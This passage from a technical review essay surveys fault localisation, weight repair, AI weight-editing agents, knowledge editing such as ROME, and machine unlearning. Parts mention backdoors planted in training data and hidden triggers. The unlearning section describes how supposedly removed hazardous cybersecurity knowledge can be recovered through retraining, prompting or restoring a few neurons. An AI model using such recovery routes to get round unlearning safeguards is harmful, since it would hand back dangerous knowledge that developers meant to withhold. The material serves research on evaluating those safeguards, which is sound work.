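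The second pair of figures is a fairer measure of the tools. But if a new learning rate and a new loss function each restore a network's accuracy, developers cannot tell from either fix which setting was wrong.

General-purpose language models may already be better at locating faults than the specialised tools. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues gave GPT-4 the faulty programs and asked it for possible causes. Its average recall was 0.91, but it answered with a list, and recall does not count wrong suggestions. Its training data may also have included some of the public bug reports. Still, GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models are probably better at finding such mistakes.

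All these tools look for faults that a person could correct by editing code or settings. Humbatova and colleagues list 14 types, including a wrong learning rate, a missing layer and badly prepared data, but none is a group of badly trained weights. Such tools would probably find no fault in a classifier that trained smoothly and labels most photographs correctly, even if it mislabels nearly every bicycle at dusk. Tools do best where someone has written down exact rules. *Semantic-Based Neural Network Repair* (2023) describes a tool for networks that cannot run because their layers do not fit together, and the tool repaired 93.75 per cent of a collection of real bugs.

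To find defects in the trained weights, developers can use grouping methods such as HUDD, or methods that rank neurons or weights by how much they contribute to the failures before changing them. It is hard to tell how well any of these methods work, because fault localisation has its own oracle problem. Faro and colleagues could check answers against the bugs they had planted, but when a defect arises in training, nobody has a reference answer for which weights are responsible.

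Even the collections of faults in code are small. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* reports that Neuralint's makers evaluated it on 34 faulty programs. In their critique of coverage, Kim and colleagues note that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

### Failures that come and go

Developers normally start diagnosing a failure by reproducing it, which can be difficult with language models. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model whose weights haven't changed can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

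Humanity's First Exam measures how often this happens. It has 544 questions in 136 groups, each made up of one question and three close variants, and Kelly and colleagues put every question to each model six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. A stricter score gives the chance that a model is right four times out of four on every question in a group, and the same five models averaged 86 per cent on it. One wrong answer among a group's 24 lowers its score from 1 to 0.33, because four tries drawn from the six on that question are all correct only a third of the time.

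Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use, but they do show what kinds of failure remain. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had few of the second kind. Over four tries, it got 97.9 per cent of questions right at least once and 97.5 per cent right every time. With less time to reason, it still got 97.9 per cent right at least once, but only 90.7 per cent every time. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model could already answer the additional questions it failed, but less reliably.

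Extra reasoning therefore works as a rough diagnostic test. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual questions. This suggests that many of the mathematical failures were slips that the model could correct with more reasoning, and that most of the visual failures have another cause. Some failures by smaller models show the slip in the written steps, where the model works out the right result and then gives a different one.

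Failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the groups with any failure had only one troublesome question. A model that could not count objects should fail most variants of a counting question, so if a model fails only one, a developer who trains it on counting in general might be treating a defect that it does not have. She needs to know why that particular picture is hard. Different companies' models often fail on the same variant, which suggests that the picture itself is part of the reason.

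Intermittent failures also make repairs harder to check. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly one time in ten. If a developer makes an irrelevant change and asks the question six more times, she has a 53 per cent chance of seeing only right answers and concluding that the change worked. She would need 29 right answers in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and would have to repeat the test for every other question the change might have affected.

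But an intermittent failure, unlike a steady one, gives the developer both a right and a wrong answer to the same question from the same weights. She can compare the two, as OpenAI's investigators did with answers that did and did not mention goblins, and look for the point where they diverge.

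## How well do methods that repair a trained network work?

Researchers have published dozens of methods that take a set of a network's failures, with the correct output for each, and return a changed network. Most of these methods work on image classifiers, where it is easy to count the errors a repair corrects and the new ones it introduces.

### The repair problem

A repair method starts with a network f, its weights θ, a set F of failures with their right outputs, and a set P of inputs whose outputs should stay as they are. It looks for a change to the weights, δ, such that

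- f(x; θ + δ) = y for every failure x in F with right output y
- f(x; θ + δ) = f(x; θ) for every input x in P

The developer can list F but not P, which should contain every input that the network already gets right, including those nobody has tried. Every method therefore replaces P with something it can check. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires only that accuracy on a set of test inputs falls by no more than a fixed tolerance. A repair can meet this condition and still break many outputs, as long as it corrects about as many others. Other methods check a sample of inputs, or keep δ small in the hope that a small change will have small effects.

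A classifier with only two weights shows how that hope can fail. Its score for an input x is w·x, which means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights w are (1, −1). It answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The point C = (1, 1.5) should get a "yes", but its score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Suppose that the repair must bring this score to 0.1, an increase of 0.6. The smallest change that does so, measured as a straight-line distance, is a multiple of C itself:

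δ = 0.6 × C / (1² + 1.5²) = (0.185, 0.277)

The new weights are about (1.185, −0.723), and C now gets a "yes". But the repair has caused a regression at the point D = (1, 1.6), which should get a "no". D's score rose from −0.6 to about 0.03, so it now gets a "yes".

The weights (1.55, −1) get both points right, with scores of 0.05 for C and −0.05 for D. They are 0.55 from the original weights instead of 0.33, so a method designed to keep changes small has no basis for selecting them unless D is on its list. They may not be the correct repair either, because both sets of new weights also change the answer for (1, 1.2) from "no" to "yes". Without a label for that point, nobody can tell whether this is another correction or another regression.

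### Retraining on selected failures

HUDD groups failing images by the neurons that contributed to the error, then uses the groups to choose new training data. According to You and colleagues, it picks representative images from each group, searches a separate pool for similar ones, and retrains the network with them. For example, if one group consists of bicycles at dusk, HUDD retrains the network with more images of bicycles at dusk.

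The method can be used without knowing which weights are at fault, because gradient descent adjusts all of them. It has another advantage in the two-weight example, where a search for images that resemble C may well return D, with its correct label. Retraining would then push the weights towards something like (1.55, −1), even though nobody had identified D as a risk. This only works if the pool contains such neighbours, and retraining can still change the network's outputs on images that are nothing like them.

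### Searching for better weights

Other methods try to change only the weights that seem responsible. *Arachne* (2019), by Sohn, Kang and Yoo, describes a two-step method. The developer supplies the failing inputs and a fixed number of inputs that the network gets right, and the program first looks for suspect weights. According to *NeuRecover* (2022), which presents a later method of the same type, Arachne considers only the weights leading into the final layer. For each one, it calculates how strongly the loss on the failing inputs responds to the weight and how much the weight contributes to the layer's output. It treats weights with a large impact as suspects.

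In the second step, Arachne searches for better values with particle swarm optimisation. It creates many candidate settings of the suspect weights, called particles, and scores each by how many failures it corrects and how many right outputs it keeps. It then moves each particle partly towards the best setting that particle has found and partly towards the best found by any particle, and repeats the process. The later version of Arachne that You and colleagues tested uses a similar search called differential evolution.

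The first step finds weights that can change the wrong output, but those weights may not be faulty. A weight that contributes strongly to the output "motorbike" may also help the network classify thousands of motorbikes correctly. The second step protects those correct classifications only if the program checks some of them.

NeuRecover uses the network's training history to narrow down which weights may be causing a failure. It looks for inputs that the network got right earlier in training and now gets wrong, and compares the weights from then and now. This gives the developer something close to an earlier version without the defect, but only for failures on inputs that the network once got right.

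### Provable repair

A third approach turns the repair into a problem that a computer can solve exactly. For example, Bollig's small network approximates the larger of two numbers. For the inputs 100 and 0, its three neurons output 33, 0 and 103. The final layer multiplies these by 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 and adds 0.07, which gives 107.9 instead of 100. If the developer changes only the final layer, the neuron outputs stay fixed, and each requirement on the result becomes a linear inequality in that layer's four numbers. Linear programming, a standard procedure, can then find the best solution to these inequalities.

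Suppose she requires a result within 0.5 of 100 for this input, and within 0.1 of the right answer for two inputs that already work, (3, 2) and (4, 9). If she measures the size of a repair by adding up the changes to the individual numbers, the smallest repair that meets these requirements lowers 0.97 to about 0.898 and changes nothing else. The three results are then 100.5, 2.98 and 9.03. But the input (100, 10), which gave 99.5 before the repair, now gives 92.8.

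Earlier layers are harder to repair this way because changing their weights can switch later neurons on or off, so the output is no longer a linear function of the change. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this with a method called PRDNN, which uses two copies of the network. One copy keeps its original weights and determines which neurons are on, while the other receives the repair and computes the output. With the on-off pattern fixed, the output is again linear in the change to any one layer, so linear programming can find the smallest repair.

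PRDNN can also guarantee the output for infinitely many inputs, if they fill a region with flat sides, called a polytope. The simplest case is a line segment, such as all inputs from (100, 0) to (100, 10). The small network's second neuron switches on when the second number reaches about 8.85, which divides the segment into two pieces. The output changes at a constant rate on each piece, so if it is close enough to 100 when the second number is 0, 8.85 and 10, it is close enough everywhere in between. A repair therefore only has to satisfy inequalities at those three points. Repairing a polytope requires neurons such as ReLU, whose graph consists of straight pieces, while repairs of single points also work with other kinds.

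The guarantee covers only the inputs that the developer lists, either as single points or as whole polytopes. In the small network, final-layer weights of 1.70, 0.45 and 0.44 with a bias of −0.70 keep the whole segment within one unit of 100, and the input pairs (3, 2) and (4, 9) still give the right outputs. However, the pair (4, 93) now gives 80.3, where the original network gave 92.79. Similarly, a proof about one photograph of a bicycle covers those pixel values, but it does not cover a photograph taken a second later unless a listed polytope contains it.

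The developer could add more polytopes, but each adds inequalities, and a large network has a vast number of on-off patterns. Sun and colleagues observe that methods with formal guarantees often struggle with larger networks. The guarantee also depends on someone knowing the right output for every point in the polytope, so the method works best where people can write a partial specification.

### Sixteen methods on the same images

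To compare published repair methods, You and colleagues ran 16 of them under the same conditions. Six change the whole model, two change particular layers and eight change particular neurons. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), faces (UTKFace), everyday objects (CIFAR10), the same kinds of object in a mixture of colour and grey images (CIFAR10S), and photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet). For each method, one set of images was available for making the repair and another for selecting the best version, and they measured the result on a third. They ran everything three times.

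| What the methods change | Mean relative change in accuracy | Share of failures corrected | Share of all test images newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

On average, even the best group of methods corrected only about one failure in seven and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. These averages seem to leave out the worst results. When a method lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent, You and colleagues marked the network as corrupted and gave no figure. This happened in five of the 30 pairings of a whole-model method with an image set, three of them on ImageNet. Neither of the layer methods could run on all five networks.

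The repair rates only make sense as shares of the images that the original network got wrong, although the printed formula divides the number of corrected images by the number of all test images. On the digits, for example, a method called HybridRepair has a repair rate of 27.3 per cent, but the original network was wrong on only 2.1 per cent of images. The regression rate is a share of all test images. At least one entry is probably a misprint, since HybridRepair's listed regression rate of 34.27 per cent on CIFAR10S would have reduced accuracy to about 34 per cent, but the reported accuracy is 65.10 per cent.

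The ImageNet network originally misclassified about 7,075 of 25,000 test photographs. FSGMix, which creates altered copies of the training images based on a sample of failures and then fine-tunes the network on them, corrected 12.96 per cent of those errors, or about 917 photographs. It also caused the network to misclassify photographs it had previously got right, amounting to 3.51 per cent of the whole test set, or about 878. After more than 25 hours of computing, the network was right on roughly 40 more photographs, and accuracy rose from 71.70 to 71.86 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that about 1,800 photographs had switched between right and wrong.

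Arachne changed much less. On the same photographs, it corrected about 24 wrong results and broke about 28 right ones. It corrected 12.7 per cent of the failures on handwritten digits, but only 0.34 per cent on ImageNet. A study by You and colleagues found that repairs were generally weaker on larger and more complex models. Their largest network has 249 layers but is still tiny compared with a current language model, and they did not test any language models.

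Some repairs did increase accuracy noticeably. HUDD achieved a relative gain of about 5 per cent on CIFAR10S, or roughly 330 more correct answers among 10,000 images. The repaired network misclassified about 660 images that the original had classified correctly, so the repair must have corrected nearly 1,000 others. This is worthwhile if all errors are equally serious, but it may not be if the new errors include, for example, pedestrians that a car used to recognise.

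The repairs also affected properties that the methods were not designed to change. HUDD made the network easier to fool with slightly altered images in all five tests. Most effects on fairness were small, but on the face images a layer method, 3M-DNN, worsened a measure of equal treatment between racial groups by 44 per cent, while a neuron method, INNER, improved it by 34 per cent. No method was in the best group on every measure, and those that corrected more failures usually caused more regressions. GenMuNN caused almost no regressions, but it corrected no failures on four of the five sets of images.

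You and colleagues also tried keeping the original network and combining its answers with the repaired network's, for instance by averaging the two networks' confidence in each label. This reduced the side effects and kept accuracy fairly high, but it requires running both networks on every image. They point out that it doesn't address the cause of the side effects, which researchers still need to explain.

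### An attempt to avoid every regression

Customers of the Japanese technology company Fujitsu wanted repairs with no regressions. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* that many customers are not computing experts and expect the same of a neural network as of ordinary software. The team's network sorted images of cars into seven classes and was trained on part of a collection of 10,186 images. The team tried to correct its errors on particular kinds of image, such as partly hidden cars, without breaking anything else.

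They would have used NeuRecover, but nobody had recorded the network's training history, so they used a simplified version called NeuRecoverLite. It looks for weights that have a large impact on the failing images, removes those that also have a large impact on the images the network gets right, and adjusts the rest with a particle swarm. The score of each candidate is, apart from terms for the loss:

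(failures corrected / all failures) + α × (right answers kept / right answers checked)

The constant α sets the penalty for a regression. In the strictest version, a candidate that breaks even one of the checked images scores zero.

The team tried 66 settings and ran each ten times. For partly hidden cars, some settings kept overall accuracy from falling, but every setting caused regressions, meaning that the network failed on images it had previously handled correctly. For a second group of images, involving the fronts and backs of cars, the team found a setting that caused no regressions, but the improvement was small, and smaller still when such images had been rare in training. When the method had to avoid every regression on both the training and test images, it typically corrected one failure or none. Some settings barely changed the weights.

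Raising α reduced both regressions and corrections. Checking 1,000 right answers instead of 500 caused more regressions, which surprised the team. They suggest that each broken image then counts for less in the score. But a larger sample should also contain more broken images, so this explanation seems incomplete. The method also favoured failures that were easy to correct or had many similar cases, because every correction earned the same score, regardless of its importance to the customer.

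The successful settings probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, since Nakagawa and colleagues searched for them by hand and reported the runs that broke the fewest test images. They say that nobody can guarantee a repair will cause no regressions on unknown data. They still see some value in a repair that breaks none of the known images, because a customer may at least want proof that known problems are gone.

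### Repairs in 2026

More recent methods look for the fault more carefully before changing the network. Sun and colleagues' method, SHARPEN, estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to a wrong output, then adjusts the neurons with the highest estimates, using a search that learns which weights should change together. They tested it on three types of defect, including backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker hides in the training data so that the network gives any image with the pattern a label the attacker chose. On a score that combines how well the defect is repaired with how much accuracy the network keeps, SHARPEN beat the best earlier methods by up to 10.56 per cent on backdoors, 5.78 per cent on deliberately altered images and 11.82 per cent on unfairness.

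The repair typically reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent. Even a loss of two percentage points would mean 500 additional errors on a test set of 25,000 images. SHARPEN also finds the neurons responsible for a backdoor by comparing the faulty network with a clean one, which the developer of the bicycle classifier does not have.

AI agents that edit weights directly have achieved much higher repair rates, mostly on defects with a known correction. In Faro and colleagues' benchmark, where agents have to undo planted bugs, GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 96.5 per cent of the lost performance on image classifiers. The 25-minute time limit lowered some agents' scores. On a subset of nine networks, Gemini 4 Neon recovered an average of 25 per cent in that time and 83 per cent in two hours. But Faro and colleagues designed the bugs to only move, reorder or change the sign of what the network has learned,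 so the weights still contain everything an agent needs for the repair.

The same is true of many mistakes engineers make when moving a working model to a new system, such as storing a table of weights in the wrong order. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave vision models with faults of this type to Claude Opus 5.5, usually without telling it whether anything was wrong. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones alone. No edit lowered a model's score by more than 0.03 points. Understanding the fault mattered a great deal. Claude repaired the model in 115 of 124 runs with a correct diagnosis and in none of the 13 with a wrong one.

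Li and colleagues then wrote an ordinary script using what they knew about the faults and the agent's solutions. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, and the agent repaired 33. On another 15 models, with five types of fault that were new to both, the agent repaired all 15 and the script only four. An agent therefore seems most useful when nobody knows what kind of fault to look for. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a less successful case, in which an agent had to correct a distorted prediction for one group of patients. When the agent had to find the distortion itself, it picked the wrong group in all three runs. Even when the agent was given the group and a calculator, a script that ran in 0.2 seconds did slightly better.

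Damage from training is harder to undo. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 138 repairs of small networks. It passed all 59 in which the correct repair could be worked out from the weights alone, but only 25 of the 79 in which the repaired network had to perform well on photographs that Astra had not seen. In many of those 79, someone had trained the last layers of a good classifier further on wrongly labelled photographs, and Astra had to undo this. In the group of tasks with the most failures, it failed 31 of 43 times. It had estimated the size of the repair and never ran the repaired network to check.

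This limit may not last long. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also gave eight models 30 of the cases that GPT-6 Astra had found hardest, covering repair and nine other kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra passed 43 per cent of them, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 97 per cent. Only GPT-6.2 Astra repaired the classifiers that had been damaged by training on wrongly labelled data. Those classifiers had worked well before the damage, however, so a nearly correct set of weights was known to exist.

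*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) studied flaws that networks learned from their original training data. The networks decide whether a physicist should review a request for radiotherapy planning, and four written rules determine the right answer. For some networks, the training data contained violations of one rule only together with violations of another, so the network learned to ignore the first. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but no data, and it could not run code. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three numbers per network. Fourteen of these repairs changed no correct decisions in tests on about 420,000 requests.

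These are probably the cleanest repairs of learned defects so far, but they depended on unusually good conditions. The main networks had only 433 weights and biases, and the rules gave the right answer for every request except those very close to a threshold. Claude was less reliable when the flaw was narrow or absent. It found only one of three hidden triggers that affected a small range of cases, and it cleared only two of five healthy networks when it wasn't pressed for an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on correctly labelled requests also repaired every flawed network, although it changed nearly every weight and bias.

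A model can also find a failure without finding the defect that causes it. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a model received networks that each made one wrong response in a simple game. It had to correct the network and give the shortest series of opposing moves that would expose the error. Of 18 replies, five gave the right series and four repaired the network, but only two did both.

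Agents can also repair a defect that nobody planted. Nusrat and Nusrat describe an experiment by Takehi and colleagues with a network for driving a simulated car that had never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra made it work by editing 6,073 of the network's 171,664 weights. No working version existed, but the simulation could show whether each edit helped. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* cautions that an edit which improves a test score may come from search rather than understanding. This may hardly matter for the car, because the developer can run the simulation as often as she likes, but it matters more for the bicycle classifier, because a search can protect only labelled photographs.

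## Can one fact or behaviour be changed in a language model?

Nobody can label every sentence that a language model might write, so a developer who repairs the model can check only a tiny part of its other behaviour. Knowledge editing is meant to address this problem by keeping the change narrow. An editing method adjusts a small part of the model's weights to change its answer about one fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, ideally without affecting its other behaviour. If this worked reliably, a developer could correct a false statement much as a programmer corrects a wrong line of code.

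### How ROME moves the Space Needle

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each one. Every layer adds the outputs of two components to each hidden state: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small two-stage network that processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated at which tokens and layers GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

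Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The first run records every hidden state as the model reads a sentence about the Space Needle. The second adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from giving the answer, "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, that state carried information about the answer. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the MLPs, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

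Their editing method, ROME, relies on a simple view of what an MLP does. The first stage produces a list of numbers, k, and the second multiplies k by a table of weights, W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store, in which k is a key and the result, v = Wk, is the value filed under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs its key, k\*, and a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". It finds k\* by averaging the keys from 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It finds v\* by gradient descent on the value itself, which raises the probability of "Paris" while disturbing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Then it changes W in one step:

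Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

v\* − Wk\* is the correction to the value. C is a table, estimated from Wikipedia text, of how heavily ordinary text uses each part of the keys. Its inverse shifts the change towards parts that other text seldom uses. The change is rank-one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that the two numbers in a value are the scores for "Seattle" and "Paris". W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so its value is (3, 0) and the model answers "Seattle". ROME should change this value to (0, 3). If C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

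- C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1)
- Λ = (−3, 3) / 1.25 = (−2.4, 2.4)
- the new rows of W are (1.4, −1.4) and (0.6, 2.4)

The key (1, 1) now gives (0, 3), as intended. A second Seattle landmark, with the key (1, 0), had the value (2, 0) and now has (1.4, 0.6), so the model still places it in Seattle. Without C in the formula, the model would have placed it in Paris. But a third landmark, with the key (0.5, 1), goes from (2, 0) to (−0.7, 2.7), so the model now places it in Paris. Real keys have thousands of numbers and overlap much less, but the formula still guarantees the result only for k\*.

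In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing and 99.8 per cent after a ROME edit. Meng and colleagues seemed to have found where the model stores its facts and used that knowledge to change them.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the first achievement had anything to do with the second. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact and each of several layers, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to the layer with how well ROME worked there. They measured the success of an edit as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, p:

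(p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

If tracing shows where to edit, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to the early and middle layers changed them anyway.

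The correlation was weak partly because ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success is no evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Hase and colleagues also tried four other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the version closest to causal tracing, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but ignoring them and picking an early or middle layer still worked better.

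Causal tracing finds a state that can restore a model's answer. An edit can work anywhere it can override that answer, and a network may have many such places, so a successful edit may not show where the answer came from. The same doubt applies to any repair method that starts by locating the responsible part of the network, as Arachne does. Even if the repair works, the defect may be elsewhere and still affect the network's output on other inputs.

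Locating the fault clearly helped Claude Opus 5.5 repair vision models in Li and colleagues' experiment. But people had planted those faults, so each had a definite location and a known correction. A fact that a model learned from thousands of texts may have neither. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

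### Edits under realistic conditions

Researchers have usually tested edits under forgiving conditions. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the ones that a model got wrong. They made each edit separately, starting from the original model, and scored the result both in the usual way and in a way closer to real use. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023:

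| Method | How it works | Success, usual test | Success, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | Rank-one change | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Extension of ROME to many facts at once | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | A second network predicts the change | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | Added memory | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Added memory | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average on the realistic test was 38.5 per cent. Much of the difference comes from two features of the usual test that reveal information about the correct answer. For example, one question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. If the edited model begins with the wrong first name, the usual testing program replaces it with "Horacio" and has the model continue from there. The program also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which removes anything false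 the model adds after "Coppola". GRACE and WISE failed mainly by adding false text after a correct answer. Putting instructions before the question can also lower scores. On Llama-3-8B, a newer model, this reduced GRACE's score from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent even with the other features of the usual test in place, while ROME's fell only from 98.5 to 93.0.

Fine-tuning, which doesn't rely on a theory of where a model stores facts, did slightly better than ROME on Llama-2 and about as well on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3 it did worse, scoring 56.0 per cent against ROME's 69.1 per cent. ROME's account of how models store facts therefore gives it no consistent advantage over fine-tuning.

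An edit should also work when the question is rephrased. CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing edits, puts unrelated text before its rephrased questions. Even on the usual test, the average success rate on CounterFact fell from 96.5 per cent for the original wording to 40.5 per cent for the rephrased questions. Single edits seldom disturbed unrelated facts, but the control questions were about very different subjects. For example, the control question for an edit about Grete Stern's marriage was when London's clock tower was built.

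Facts that follow from the edited one are harder to change. A model that places the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, and a model that has learned whom Stern married should be able to say whom Coppola married. ROME's formula guarantees neither. It stores the new value under the key for "Grete Stern", and a question about Coppola produces a different key. Yang and colleagues did not test this kind of reasoning, so their 38.5 per cent measures only whether the model can repeat the corrected fact.

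Developers would also need to correct more than one fact. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model in succession, the average success rate fell to about 10 per cent. The two-number example suggests one reason. Suppose that, after the Space Needle has been moved to Paris, a developer notices that the third landmark has moved there too and uses ROME to move it back to Seattle. The rows of W become about (1.72, 1.14) and (0.28, −0.14), and the Space Needle's value becomes (2.86, 0.14), so the second edit has also returned the Space Needle to Seattle. ROME calculates C once, from ordinary text, so the formula does not protect earlier edits. In a real model each edit would disturb the others far less, but the small disturbances from a thousand edits to the same table can add up.

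All three models are small and old by current standards, and newer editing methods may do better. But the weaknesses of the usual test don't depend on the model, so they cast doubt on any success rate measured with that test.

### Unlearning

Sometimes a developer wants to remove a fact from a model without replacing it, for instance because the fact is private or could help someone attack a computer system. Unlearning methods train or edit the model so that it stops giving answers that reveal the fact. As with edits that replace a fact, it is hard to tell whether the method has removed the knowledge or only overridden it.

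In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some of the figures are given in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some of the models scored close to chance on a standard multiple-choice test, as if they had forgotten the material. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the text of each answer, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, returning a very small share of the neurons to their earlier state recovered some of the suppressed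 answers.

Earlier work reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. In Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), an attacker retrains the model on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tests it on others that cannot be inferred from them. 凤凰网 reports that accuracy on those other facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but different questions and carefully chosen prompts suggested otherwise.

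Some researchers think such tests underrate how well unlearning works. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so a tester may be teaching the model what she believes she is recovering. Deeb and Roger's separation of the two groups of facts answers part of this objection. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of probabilities seems to avoid it, because it involves no further training. The objection applies more strongly to their experiment with restored neurons, since the restored weights come from the model that had the knowledge, though it would be surprising if so few neurons held so many answers by themselves.

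Whether knowledge has been removed from a model also depends on how removal is defined. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or other input can bring it back while the weights stay fixed. By this standard, two common unlearning methods erase knowledge, although light fine-tuning can restore some of it. This standard may be enough for a company that lets people use a model only through its website, but a company that publishes the weights has to assume that someone will train them further.

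Related facts make unlearning even harder. Suppose a model has unlearned where the Space Needle is but still knows that it was built for the 1962 World's Fair and that the fair took place in Seattle. It can then work out the answer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that such reasoning often recovers an unlearned fact. The paper proposes mapping the facts that support the target fact, finding the smallest set of links whose removal would cut every route to it, and unlearning those too. A developer who uses this method to remove one fact must also make the model forget others that are true and harmless.

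*ShadowBench* (2026) measures this problem with indirect questions about the person or thing a model was supposed to forget. Three unlearning methods reduced Qwen3-8B's score on these questions from 100 to between 58 and 69. But its score on control questions also fell, from 100 to about 75, so much of the apparent forgetting may have been general damage to the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct seemed to forget more, scoring 35 to 40 on the indirect questions, but its score on the control questions also fell, to between 37 and 52.

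The best case for unlearning comes from a stricter definition of it. Certified unlearning requires a proof that the changed model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the data in question. For every set S of possible weights, a certified method must satisfy

P(the unlearned weights are in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the retrained weights are in S) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Small values of ε and δ give a strong guarantee. A model that merely blocks an answer would not qualify, since a model trained without the data has nothing to block. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues for keeping the word for the formal definition, and against using it when a model only refuses certain questions or gives a replacement answer. On this view, Shone and Dunlap's results show that many methods are not unlearning in the strict sense, which leaves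 open whether unlearning is possible.

Proofs that a model is no longer influenced by particular training data exist mainly for models much simpler than deep networks. Such a proof also does not guarantee that the model has lost a fact stated in that data. If other training documents imply the fact, the model may still reproduce it, as may a model retrained without the deleted data.

A more practical approach is to prepare for removal before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that store knowledge from each chosen source in a separate component, called a sink, that developers can switch off. With the Harry Potter sink off, a model scored about the same as a retrained one on 200 fill-in-the-gap questions about the books. When given the books' opening words, it continued with text about a city council meeting. Localisation works here because the developers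 decided in advance where the knowledge would go. However, they also had to know what they might want to remove, and developers can rarely anticipate a wrong output.

### Edits made by AI models

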